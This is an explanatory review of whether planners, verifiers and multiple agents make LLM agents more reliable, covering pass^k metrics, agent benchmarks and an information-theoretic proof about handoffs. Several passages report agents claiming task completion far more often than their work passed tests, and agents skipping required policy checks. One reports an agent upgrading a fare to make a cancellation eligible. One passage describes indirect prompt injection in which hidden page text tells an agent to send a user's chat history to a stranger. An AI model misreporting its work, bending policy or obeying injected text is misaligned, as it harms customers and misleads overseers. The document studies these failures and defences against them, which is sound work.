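# Whether planners, independent verifiers and multiple agents make LLM agents more reliable than a single tool-using agent

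## What the designs are and how reliability is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as looking up a record, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies use these agents to repair software, search the web and answer customers. The code and prompts around the model are called its scaffold, which determines what input the model receives, when it runs and what happens to its output. The simplest scaffold runs one model in one loop with a set of tools. Engineers often add a planning stage, a checker, a memory store or more agents. Each addition costs money and takes time, and researchers disagree about how much it improves reliability.

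### One loop, step by step

Suppose an airline customer wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. The rules in this example come from the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

1. The scaffold sends the model the airline's policy, a list of tools and the customer's message.
2. The model has no booking to work from yet, so it asks for a user ID and a reservation number.
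3. The customer supplies both. The model outputs a tool call that requests the reservation, and the scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the text the model will see next.
4. The record shows an economy fare. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets and allows them on other fares if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. The model therefore makes a second call, to search Wednesday's flights.
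5. The model describes the new flight and the price difference, asks for a payment method, and asks the customer for an explicit yes.
6. After the yes, the model calls the tool that rewrites the reservation.
7. The model confirms the change to the customer and the loop ends.

The single-agent baseline is one model that uses tools in a single loop, with no separate planner, verifier or other agent. Researchers often call this arrangement ReAct, after an earlier paper in which a model alternated written reasoning with actions.

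Only step 6 is a mutating call, meaning one that changes something in the world. The calls in steps 3 and 4 only read data. Step 6 is also the dangerous step, because the airline's tools do not enforce the airline's rules. If the ticket had been basic economy and the model had missed that, the change would have gone through without an error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this a silent policy violation and contrasts it with a retail tool that checks an order's status itself and returns an error when the rules forbid a cancellation. The agent can then try something else. A policy violation is any action that breaks a written rule in the agent's instructions or skips a required step, whether or not the task succeeds.

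### Where the additions attach

A planner would come right after step 1. In a planner-executor design, one call writes a plan (identify the customer, read the reservation, check the fare, search, confirm, update) and later calls carry it out. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a version in which the planning call has no access to tools and a fresh prompt then receives the plan. Other software can also check a written plan before the agent acts. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan as a small program. In the paper's example, a plan for a cancellation looks up the reservation and the booking time but omits the required check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip, so an automated prover rejects it before the agent calls any tools.

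A verifier would sit between steps 5 and 6. It is a component, separate from the acting call, that judges a proposed action, a plan or a final answer, and it may be a model or ordinary code. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model that reads the whole conversation and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then either allows a call that would change data or blocks it with a sentence or two about what is missing. If the agent tried to rewrite the reservation before the customer had agreed, the tool would not run, and the agent would be told to get confirmation first and would then try again. This block-and-revise loop adds one model call for each change the agent proposes, while read-only calls bypass the verifier. The paper calls the component a sub-agent, but it is a verifier rather than a second agent because it gives one judgement per proposed call and runs no loop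 of its own.

External memory matters when a customer changes the subject before a request is finished. If the customer answers step 5 with a question about bags on a different booking, the plain loop has only the growing transcript to show that the flight change is still open. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead uses code to store each open request's position in a flowchart of the policy. Before every reply, a verifier updates the position and passes the agent the next unmet step.

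The plain loop already gives the model some feedback by returning tool results to it. Designers add stronger forms, such as a block message. The agent might also reread the reservation after step 6 and compare it with what the customer accepted, or review a failed attempt and start over. Yao and colleagues did not test starting over because, they argued, a real service agent gets only one chance with a customer.

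A second agent has its own loop and its own view of the work. Usually an orchestrator assigns subtasks to other agents and combines their results. Here, one agent could search flights and another could work out the fare difference while the orchestrator talks to the customer, though a single flight change probably doesn't need this much machinery. The labels also overlap in practice. Starace's Planner-Actor-Rater design has one role that splits up the task, one that acts and one that reviews progress, so it is a planner, a verifier and a multi-agent system at once. If the full design performs better, we can't tell from that result alone which part produced the gain.

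### Reliability apart from capability

An agent's reliability is how far someone can count on it, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, following aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a request is rephrased or a tool fails. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how bad its failures are.

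None of these is the same as being good at the task. Their measure of outcome consistency, for example, averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, as does one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the study's overall reliability score rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Repeated runs diverged even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, so its results compare models and don't show whether a different design around the same model would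 narrow the gap between accuracy and reliability.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Studies that compare designs mostly use simpler measures. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the working attempt. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and a company needs every attempt to succeed.

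To estimate them, run each task n times and count the successes, c. Then average over tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, six pairs are possible and three of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Pass@2 is 1, because any pair includes at least one success. Squaring the success rate of 3/4 would give 0.56, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. When n and k are both 4, pass^4 is the share of tasks that succeed in all four runs.

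In *PolicyGuide*, Kang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as a single-agent baseline four times on each of 50 airline tasks. Its average success rate (pass^1) was 0.64, and the share of tasks it completed in all four runs (pass^4) was 0.46. If every task had offered the same 64% chance of success, pass^4 would have been about 0.17 (0.64^4).

| Airline tasks | pass^1 | pass^1 to the fourth power | Measured pass^4 |
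|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.640 | 0.17 | 0.460 |
| 24 where the agent must refuse | 0.865 | 0.56 | 0.750 |
| 26 where it must make a change | 0.433 | 0.04 | 0.192 |

The gap arises because failures cluster on certain tasks. The rates imply that GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four runs on 23 tasks, which account for 92 of its 128 successes. On the other 27 tasks, it succeeded in only 36 of 108 runs. An agent with a pass^1 of 0.64 could have a pass^4 anywhere from 0.17, if every task were equally likely to fail, to 0.64, if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. GPT 5.4 is closer to the second case. Some of the clustering occurs because refusing is easier than carrying out a permitted change correctly, but failures also cluster within each of these two groups of tasks. The sample is small, so a single task changes pass^4 by two percentage points, and the standard error is about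 seven points.

### How errors add up within a run

Pass^k concerns repeated attempts. A related calculation concerns the steps inside one attempt. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. At 98% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task an agent can finish at a success rate s:

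H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99%, that rises to about 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds, which is why a component that catches even a few errors per hundred steps looks attractive in theory.

As Sinha and colleagues state, the formula assumes that each step has the same accuracy regardless of what came before and that any single mistake makes the task fail.

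The first assumption failed in their own experiment. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, then asked them at each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best performer in that test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the conversation history. The more errors the history held, the worse the models did at turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. So for models without such reasoning, p^t can overestimate the success rate. Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, because an agent that meets a mix of easy and hard tasks will finish more of them than p^t gives when calculated from its average step accuracy.

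The second assumption fails because agents can repair mistakes, though they often don't. If a search returns the wrong date, the agent can search again. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to examine runs by the small model Qwen3-8B. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 96% of the runs contained an explicit error, and Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps. A stronger model might do much better. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the study included only failed runs, it cannot show how many errors agents repair in runs that succeed.

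Steps also differ in the damage they can do. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. It renamed an account and sent a question to the wrong colleague, then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A per-step error rate gives those two actions the same weight as any harmless lookup. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" and finds that runs tend to either go fine or derail badly. That seems about right. The 67% is a useful starting point for a 20-step task, but it poorly predicts how any particular agent will do.

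### What the benchmarks score

GAIA is a set of 466 general-assistant questions at three levels of difficulty. To answer them, an agent has to browse the web, read files and combine several facts. A fixed scorer compares only the final answer with the reference, so a lucky guess gets full credit. Most studies use the validation questions. Their answers are public, so an agent with web access might find them.

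SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which software developers screened for clarity and fair tests. After the agent edits the code, the benchmark runs tests that the fix should make pass and tests that passed before and should still pass. The benchmark doesn't detect problems that the tests don't cover, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

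τ-bench, the source of the flight example, puts the agent in conversation with a customer whom another language model plays. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information. τ²-bench, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, keeps those two domains and adds telecom support, where the customer also has to act, for instance by switching off airplane mode. Its standard telecom set has 114 tasks. The simulated customers make mistakes of their own: Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom ones, though fewer than a third of the retail errors were critical.

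Many of the original 50 airline tasks were faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of them because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cases in which a type error in the grading marked correct actions as wrong. The τ³-bench release later changed 29 of the 50 tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), so scores from different versions are not comparable. A wrong answer key also makes a task fail in the same way on every run, so some of the clustering in GPT 5.4's results may come from the tasks rather than the model.

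Even when the answer key is correct, the final database does not show how the agent arrived at the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026), in *VAKRA*, raise the same objection to benchmarks that score only answers or task success. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini was asked to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had already flown. τ²-bench gave it full credit. They counted 29 rule violations by the same unguarded agent across 50 airline tasks. That count is strict, because the rule on flown flights requires a call to one dedicated tool, and an agent that worked out the answer from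 the dates in the reservation would still break it.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer test, which accepts any earlier lookup that would have supplied the same information. In its example, a customer claims to have booked that morning, and the agent cancels under the 24-hour rule without looking up the booking date. The customer happens to be telling the truth, so the database ends up correct. Across six models, agents skipped such checks in 8 to 17% of the successful runs that included a call to change the database. Pass^1 and pass^k count all of these runs as successes. A stricter measure, safe success, counts only tasks that the agent completes without violating policy.

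## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

When an agent skips a required lookup and still gets full marks, the model that skipped the lookup also decided to go ahead and declared the job finished. Some researchers conclude that separate components should make these decisions. Others reply that each extra component has to work from less information than the single agent had. A third group expects that whether extra components help will depend on the task. People who build agents for a living hold all three positions, and at least one has changed position in print.

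### Separate the roles

Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeReAct* that the plain loop ties problem-solving to deciding whether a proposed action should reach the outside world and whether the task is complete. One model makes both decisions from a transcript that mixes tool results with its own earlier reasoning. Suppose the airline agent misreads a basic economy ticket as ordinary economy and writes that changes are allowed. That sentence is now in the transcript next to the real record, and the mistake leads the model to approve the change and later report success.

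Vohra and colleagues add two gates. A critic judges each command before it runs, and if the critic rejects the command or isn't confident enough, nothing happens. After each action, another component rewrites a short statement of the facts that tool results support, leaving out the agent's unverified reasoning. The run can end in success only when that statement supports it. The critic doesn't judge strategy. It checks things like safety, syntax and the task's explicit requirements, so it can be a smaller model than the one doing the work. (In their tests the design helped weaker models most and did little for the success rate of the strongest.)

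In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents wrongly certify their own work on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and written instructions to produce files and other outputs. A language model extracted 509 separate instructions from the material the agents could see, and seven models followed 80% to 86% of them. But the agents claimed completion 29 to 38 percentage points more often than their work passed the official tests.

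The agents never saw those tests, and requirements missing from their instructions may explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain most of it, because Li and colleagues matched 573 of the 585 test functions to visible instructions, although only 406 of the matches were fine-grained. The gap shows that agents overstate their success, but not that a second model would have judged the work better. Li and colleagues prefer evidence from software where they can get it. If a task calls for an array of numbers, for example, their system marks the requirement as met only after a validator has checked the file's location, shape and data type, and that every value is finite. Vague or subjective requirements remain advice to the agent.

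The case for a separate verifier also rests on the idea that checking can be easier than producing. It is hard to factor a large number but easy to check the factors by multiplying them. Changing a flight takes a conversation, a search and a price calculation, but checking the rule on basic economy only requires reading one field of one record. To check the answer to a research question, though, a verifier may have to redo much of the research.

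A verifier also has to catch the errors that this agent makes. If the agent gets a share e of its actions wrong and the verifier misses a share m of those errors, the share of all actions that are undetected errors is e × m. With e at 10% and m at 20%, that is 2%. But an ambiguous policy that misled the agent may mislead the verifier in the same way, and m is then close to 1 for those errors. For this reason, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an automated verifier of plans use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner.

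Another argument concerns context, the text a model receives on a given call. In a single loop, the context grows with every tool result. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase. Side questions keep coming up, such as how an existing service handles logins or where the date-formatting code is. Answering them doesn't require the whole project history, but every file the agent opens to do so stays in its context. A subagent, meaning an agent that another agent starts for a subtask, can read those files in its own context and return a short answer.

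Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, considers this a better reason for subagents than speed, because every token in the orchestrator's context competes for the model's attention. Garg draws on a single incident and presents the argument as exploratory. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) applies the same idea to search. One agent plans the research, and others explore parts of the question in parallel, each with its own context. The programmer Simon Willison, who had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication, said this account changed his mind.

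The argument for a separate planner is partly about security. Web pages, emails and documents can contain hidden instructions aimed at an agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In a plain loop, the model chooses its next action after reading the page, so it may obey a line telling it to send the user's chat history to a stranger. In a planner-executor design, the planner lists the actions before the agent opens the page, so the hidden text can't add a step, as Del Rosario and colleagues explain.

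Hidden text can still corrupt the content of the planned steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. The agent follows the plan correctly, but whoever controls the website gets a message into the chief executive's inbox. The researchers therefore add other defences, such as giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs, so that it can't send email during a step that needs only a calculator. Hidden text can also influence the plan itself if the first plan turns out to be wrong and the planner reads raw tool results to revise it.

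They also expect savings, because an expensive model can write the plan and a cheaper one can carry it out. Anthropic has recommended this split to its customers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, its Fable 5 model reached 96% of its solo performance on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, at 46% of the cost, when it planned for workers running the cheaper Sonnet 5. Performance fell slightly, so on this evidence the split makes runs cheaper but not more reliable, although a company could spend the savings on checks.

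### Keep one agent

Opponents of these designs worry most about handoffs between agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) draws on experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

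Yan argues that copying the user's original request to both subagents doesn't solve this. In a real product, the request comes out of a long conversation and several tool calls, and any detail of those might affect what the subtask means. Yan therefore wants agents to share their full record of work. Even then, each action settles small questions that nobody specified, and two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may come out in different styles. Yan's default is a single loop in which every action is based on everything before it. For tasks too long for one context, Yan suggests using a model to compress the history into key details and decisions, but warns that this is hard to get right.

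Neubig makes a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, based on work on OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. The essay dates from when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were leading models. It examines CodeR, a system with separate agents to manage the work, reproduce the bug, locate the fault, edit the code and verify the result. This structure works as long as the problem fits it. But if the verifier needs to search for the faulty file, it can't, because only another agent has the search tool. And if the agent that locates the fault passes on only a summary, the editor may lack a detail it needs. Developers also have five prompts to maintain.

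Neubig would rather give one model a few general tools, for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and put all the instructions into one prompt. Long prompts are expensive, though, and can distract the model. Neubig makes exceptions when one agent holds privileged information or when agents act for different people.

### The proof that a message can't beat the full context

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) states the complaint about handoffs as a theorem. Let Y be the correct answer. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far. Let M be the message one agent passes to the next, so M = g(C), where g may be random.

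The argument uses two quantities. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is how much seeing C reduces the uncertainty about Y, in bits. Tran and Kiela use the Data Processing Inequality without deriving it; steps 2 and 3 below give the standard derivation.

1. The message depends only on C (and perhaps on chance). For someone who already has C, it adds nothing about the answer: I(Y;M|C) = 0.
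2. The information that C and M together hold about Y splits up in two ways:
   I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) = I(Y;C)
   I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M)
3. I(Y;C|M) can't be negative. Therefore I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which is the Data Processing Inequality.
4. Since I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) for any X, it follows that H(Y|M) ≥ H(Y|C). The message leaves at least as much uncertainty as the full context.
5. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach from X. Take any rule that works from M. A predictor with access to C can generate a message from C in the same way as the multi-agent system, then apply the same rule to it. It will be wrong exactly as often.
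6. So any error rate that is achievable from M is also achievable from C, and Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

Steps 5 and 6 matter most for accuracy. The inequality in step 3 would not be enough by itself, because a source with more mutual information doesn't always allow a lower error rate. The imitation in step 5 supplies the missing part of the argument.

A message can pass on half of the context and still carry no information about the answer. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees both bits has one full bit of information about Y and can always answer correctly. Now suppose the message M contains only A. B is equally likely to match A or not, so I(Y;M) = 0 and the best possible error rate for an agent that sees only the message is 50%.

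But if the sender had known the question, it could have sent the XOR, which is also one bit, and the receiver would never have been wrong. The theorem's "at least" allows equality, so a handoff does no harm when the message keeps everything relevant to the answer. A handoff is risky when the sender can't tell what the receiver will need, which is also the problem in Yan's game.

### Where the proof's premises fail

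Pₑ is the error rate of a predictor that makes the best possible use of its input. Language models don't use long contexts that well, so Tran and Kiela introduce a degraded context, C̃, to represent what the model effectively gets out of C. The theorem guarantees that I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M) but not that I(Y;C̃) ≥ I(Y;M), so a good message can give the model more usable information about Y than a long context it uses poorly.

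If the two bits are far apart in a long transcript, a single agent might read each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It would then get the XOR right 68% of the time, because both readings would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If each bit instead went to a subagent with a short document, each subagent might read its bit correctly 95% of the time, and a third agent combining their reports would be right 90.5% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate a real effect. Sinha and colleagues' models did worse as planted errors built up in their history, which a fresh subagent would not have. When Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted the text, a sequential team outperformed the single agent only under heavy corruption.

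The proof also doesn't include a token budget, although Tran and Kiela are interested in comparing systems at equal budgets. The imitation in step 5 partly addresses this, because a single agent could write the same message to itself for about the same number of tokens and continue from there. But it would then have to behave as if it had seen only the message, and a model can't reliably ignore the rest of its context.

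For agents with tools, the larger problem is the assumption that M = g(C). A subagent that looks up a reservation adds a new observation, O, so M = g(C, O). The customer's messages don't reveal the fare class, so when the subagent reports "basic economy", the main agent learns something about the right answer that it couldn't have worked out from C. Step 1 therefore fails, and so does the rest of the proof. Tran and Kiela restrict their claims accordingly. They study text-only questions and list tools, vision and safety constraints as outside their scope.

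A weaker result still holds. Because I(Y;C,O) ≥ I(Y;M), an ideal single agent that made the same lookup and kept the whole record would do at least as well. The comparison therefore depends on how much each design can read, and how well, and access to tools doesn't by itself favour subagents. Ten subagents can read far more pages than will fit into one context. A single agent with the same reading to do would have to summarise its own history along the way, as Yan suggests for very long tasks. That summary is also a message computed from a fuller context, so the agent faces the same risk of losing information as a team does.

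The theorem is also a weak argument against a verifier that reports to the acting agent. In a block-and-revise loop, the agent keeps C and also receives M, and for an ideal predictor C and M together can't be worse than C alone. The loss can still occur in the verifier's ruling, if the verifier sees only part of the record and blocks a correct action. The theorem applies most strongly to a pipeline whose last agent sees only other agents' summaries. Tran and Kiela have established that rearranging text that a single agent already has, and could use perfectly, can't add information. That is a good reason to ask where a team's gains come from, but it doesn't show that a team of real agents with tools will do worse than a single agent.

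### Folding subagents back in

Practitioners have reached similar conclusions by trial. Anthropic's *Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, October 2026) reports that several corporate customers did better after merging routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main loop. In comparisons across several deployments, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay per task. Skills are packaged instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them, so it doesn't have to keep every department's rules in context all the time.

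Sarkis traces much of the excess to company structure. Each team builds an agent for its own product, so the design copies the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind its customer-facing agent and struggled to keep their tone consistent. In other proposals, newer models had made most of the structure unnecessary. The feedback was often that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm limits on the output would cover most cases. Those limits are a kind of check, so Anthropic is advising against planners and specialists much more than against verifiers.

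*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a summary on the German trade site KIberblick, reports that teams test their own subagents but nobody measures the overall result. Teams that share a prompt keep adding rules until the rules contradict each other. Anthropic recommends starting with about ten test tasks that have known good results, then merging one subagent at a time, beginning with those that wait for one another or use the same data. Builders should check which tasks changed after each merge and run every task more than once, since one regression appeared in only one of two runs.

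One customer measured roughly double the speed after merging. In another example, a support agent became faster but stopped handling delivery-date questions properly, because the main agent answered them itself without consulting the shipping specialist. This is another skipped lookup, one that the old division of roles had prevented. As KIberblick points out, the article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools, and its customers are anonymous. The article is a useful record of what experienced builders now recommend, but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

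### It depends on the work

Anthropic would still keep subagents where a single agent measurably degrades as its context fills up, where several tasks can run in parallel in contexts that the system then discards, and where one agent picks the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. KIberblick reports that builders who divide the work should do so by context, not by subject. Separating two independent lines of research works well, but separating billing from shipping may not if most customers' problems involve both.

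LangChain, which makes software for building agents, responded to Cognition's and Anthropic's June 2025 essays with *How and when to build multi-agent systems*. It made a related distinction, that work consisting mainly of reading is easier to divide among agents than work consisting mainly of writing. Agents can read the same page without interfering with each other, but if they edit the same program, their choices can each be sensible and still break it in combination.

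The hypothesis is that dividing work among agents helps when the work is separable and hurts when it is sequential. Work is separable if each worker can finish its part correctly without knowing what the others decide. It is sequential if each step needs the full result of the step before. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight in any of five weeks. Five subagents can each search one week, with perhaps a hundred fares, and report only the lowest price. The orchestrator then picks the lowest of the five, and the answer doesn't depend on anything the subagents left out. Changing the Tuesday flight is sequential, because the fare class determines whether a change is possible, the available flights determine the price, and the customer's reply determines whether to proceed. Splitting those steps among agents would save no time, and each handoff would have to include whatever the later steps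 might need.

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code gives programmers similar rules of thumb. It treats ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work, as a strong sign that subagents will help, according to @IT's *「Claude Codeでトークン浪費」の原因 Anthropicが明かす「サブエージェント」5つの使い所と止め所* (2026), a summary in a Japanese trade publication. It advises staying in one session when each step needs the complete output of the previous one.

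By April 2026 Cognition had moved some way towards this position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against several agents writing in parallel, but describes working systems in which one agent writes and the others advise or criticise. In one, a review agent reads each set of Devin's proposed code changes and reports problems back to it. The review agent finds an average of two bugs per set, and Yan classes about 58% of them as severe. These are the company's own figures, and Yan doesn't report the number of false alarms or compare the results with Devin rereading its own code.

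Yan reports that the reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand. This seems to contradict the 2025 essay's rule that agents should share everything, but the two are compatible if the agents have different jobs. An agent that continues another's work needs the earlier decisions and the reasons for them. A reviewer benefits from lacking that context because it has to work out from the code what the code does, and it can question an instruction that the coding agent simply followed. It also starts with a short context, whereas the coding agent's is full of hours of commands and false starts. The full context is useful again after the review, when Devin has to decide which reported bugs are worth fixing and which fixes would go against the user's wishes.

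Cognition's less successful experiment let a cheap, fast model consult a stronger one when it got stuck. The cheap model was poor at recognising when it needed help and at writing useful questions. The arrangement worked better between two strong models with different strengths. Yan also describes a manager agent that divides larger projects among other copies of Devin. It tended to give overly detailed instructions about code it had little information about, and agents acted as if they shared information when they didn't. So even where the work can be divided, a team of agents may fail because they communicate badly.

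As people usually put it, the hypothesis can't be tested unless someone decides in advance which tasks count as separable. Otherwise, people can explain any success by saying the task was separable and any failure by saying it wasn't. The strength of the model may also matter. Tran and Kiela cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which the benefits of agent teams shrank, and sometimes reversed, as the underlying models improved.

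### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments can answer.

1. Does an added component still help if the single agent gets the same model, tools and number of tokens? If it doesn't, a company might do better to let one agent think for longer or try again.
2. How many of an agent's actual errors does a verifier catch, and how many correct actions does it block? A verifier that shares the agent's blind spots adds cost and little else.
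3. How often must a plan change once the agent has seen the records? Frequent changes would cancel much of the security benefit, as well as the savings.
4. At what length does a crowded context lose more than a handoff does? Tran and Kiela's theorem leaves this open, and the answer may differ between models.
5. Can anyone tell before a run whether a task is separable? Builders need to know this when they choose a design, and many real tasks mix both kinds of work.
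6. Do better models make the additions unnecessary? Anthropic's customers found that they could remove planners and routers. Checks may be a different matter, since Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

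## How to compare designs fairly

A fair test of a planner, a verifier or a second agent changes only that component. Published results seldom allow such a comparison. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results on the models and nine benchmarks in their study, and found only two benchmarks with results for four or more of those models using the same scaffold. On the others, a difference between two published scores could come from the model, the scaffold or both.

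### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison first requires running each design on the same model with the same settings, such as reasoning effort. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, count GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) is well controlled. It ran three coding scaffolds with the same three models, through the same service and at the same temperature, with three independent runs of each combination. But the scaffolds were finished products that differ in prompts, tools and much else, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one component.

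Differences in tools matter just as much. If a team of agents can search the web and the single agent can't, the experiment mostly tests search. In Starace's comparison on GAIA, the scaffolds didn't all have the same tools. More tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its tools were cut from 15 to two.

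Task information is easier to overlook. One of τ-bench's included scaffolds shows the model worked examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that other researchers found overlap between the airline examples and the test tasks. For this kind of reason, *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes reporting an agent's accessible knowledge separately from its model and scaffold.

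Researchers also tend to put more effort into prompts for the design they propose than into prompts for the baseline. The plain loop itself has more than one version, and choosing a weaker one as the baseline makes any addition look better. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 retail tasks when it used the standard tool-calling format and 6 when it wrote its reasoning and actions as text, in the ReAct style.

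Different stopping rules can also make a comparison misleading. A verifier that rejects an answer gives the agent another turn, and the extra turn may help even if the verifier's comments don't. One control is to give the single agent an extra turn with a neutral request to check its work. Both designs also need the same limits on steps and time.

### Why an equal budget is ambiguous

An agent usually re-reads its whole history at every step. Suppose its instructions and tool descriptions take up P tokens and each step adds g tokens to the history. At step i, the model reads P + g(i − 1) tokens. Over k steps, the total is

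kP + gk(k − 1)/2

With P = 3,000, g = 500 and k = 20, a single agent reads 155,000 input tokens. Two agents that take 10 steps each read 52,500 tokens each, or 105,000 in total, not counting any messages between them. Both designs make 20 calls and could use the same number of thinking tokens, but the pair reads about a third fewer input tokens.

Messages reduce the saving because the second agent re-reads them at every step. If it starts from a message of m tokens, that adds 10m tokens over its 10 steps, so a 1,000-token summary adds 10,000. Passing on the first agent's full 5,000-token history adds 50,000 and brings the total back to 155,000. In this example, the whole saving comes from what the second agent doesn't read, which is also the source of the risk in Tran and Kiela's theorem.

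The table adds a third design, in which one agent does the full task three times and ordinary code selects an answer by vote. The table assumes 200 thinking tokens per step and doesn't count messages or the tokens used to combine the pair's work.

| Design | Model calls | Thinking tokens | Input tokens | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 20 steps | 20 | 4,000 | 155,000 | 20 |
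| Two agents in parallel, 10 steps each | 20 | 4,000 | 105,000 | 10 |
| Three parallel runs of one agent, with a vote | 60 | 12,000 | 465,000 | 20 |

Matching designs on elapsed time leaves out the vote's tripled token use. If they are matched on calls instead, the first two designs look equal, although the pair finishes in half the time. So if the pair and the vote were equally accurate, the choice of budget would decide which one looked better.

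A dollar cost combines some of these quantities, but it depends on prices at the time and on discounts for text that a provider has recently processed. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued for using dollar costs rather than proxies such as model size. They warned that without cost control, researchers would build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard. The total should also include failed runs, which cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones in the tests that *The Open Agent Leaderboard* summarises.

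### One model against five kinds of team

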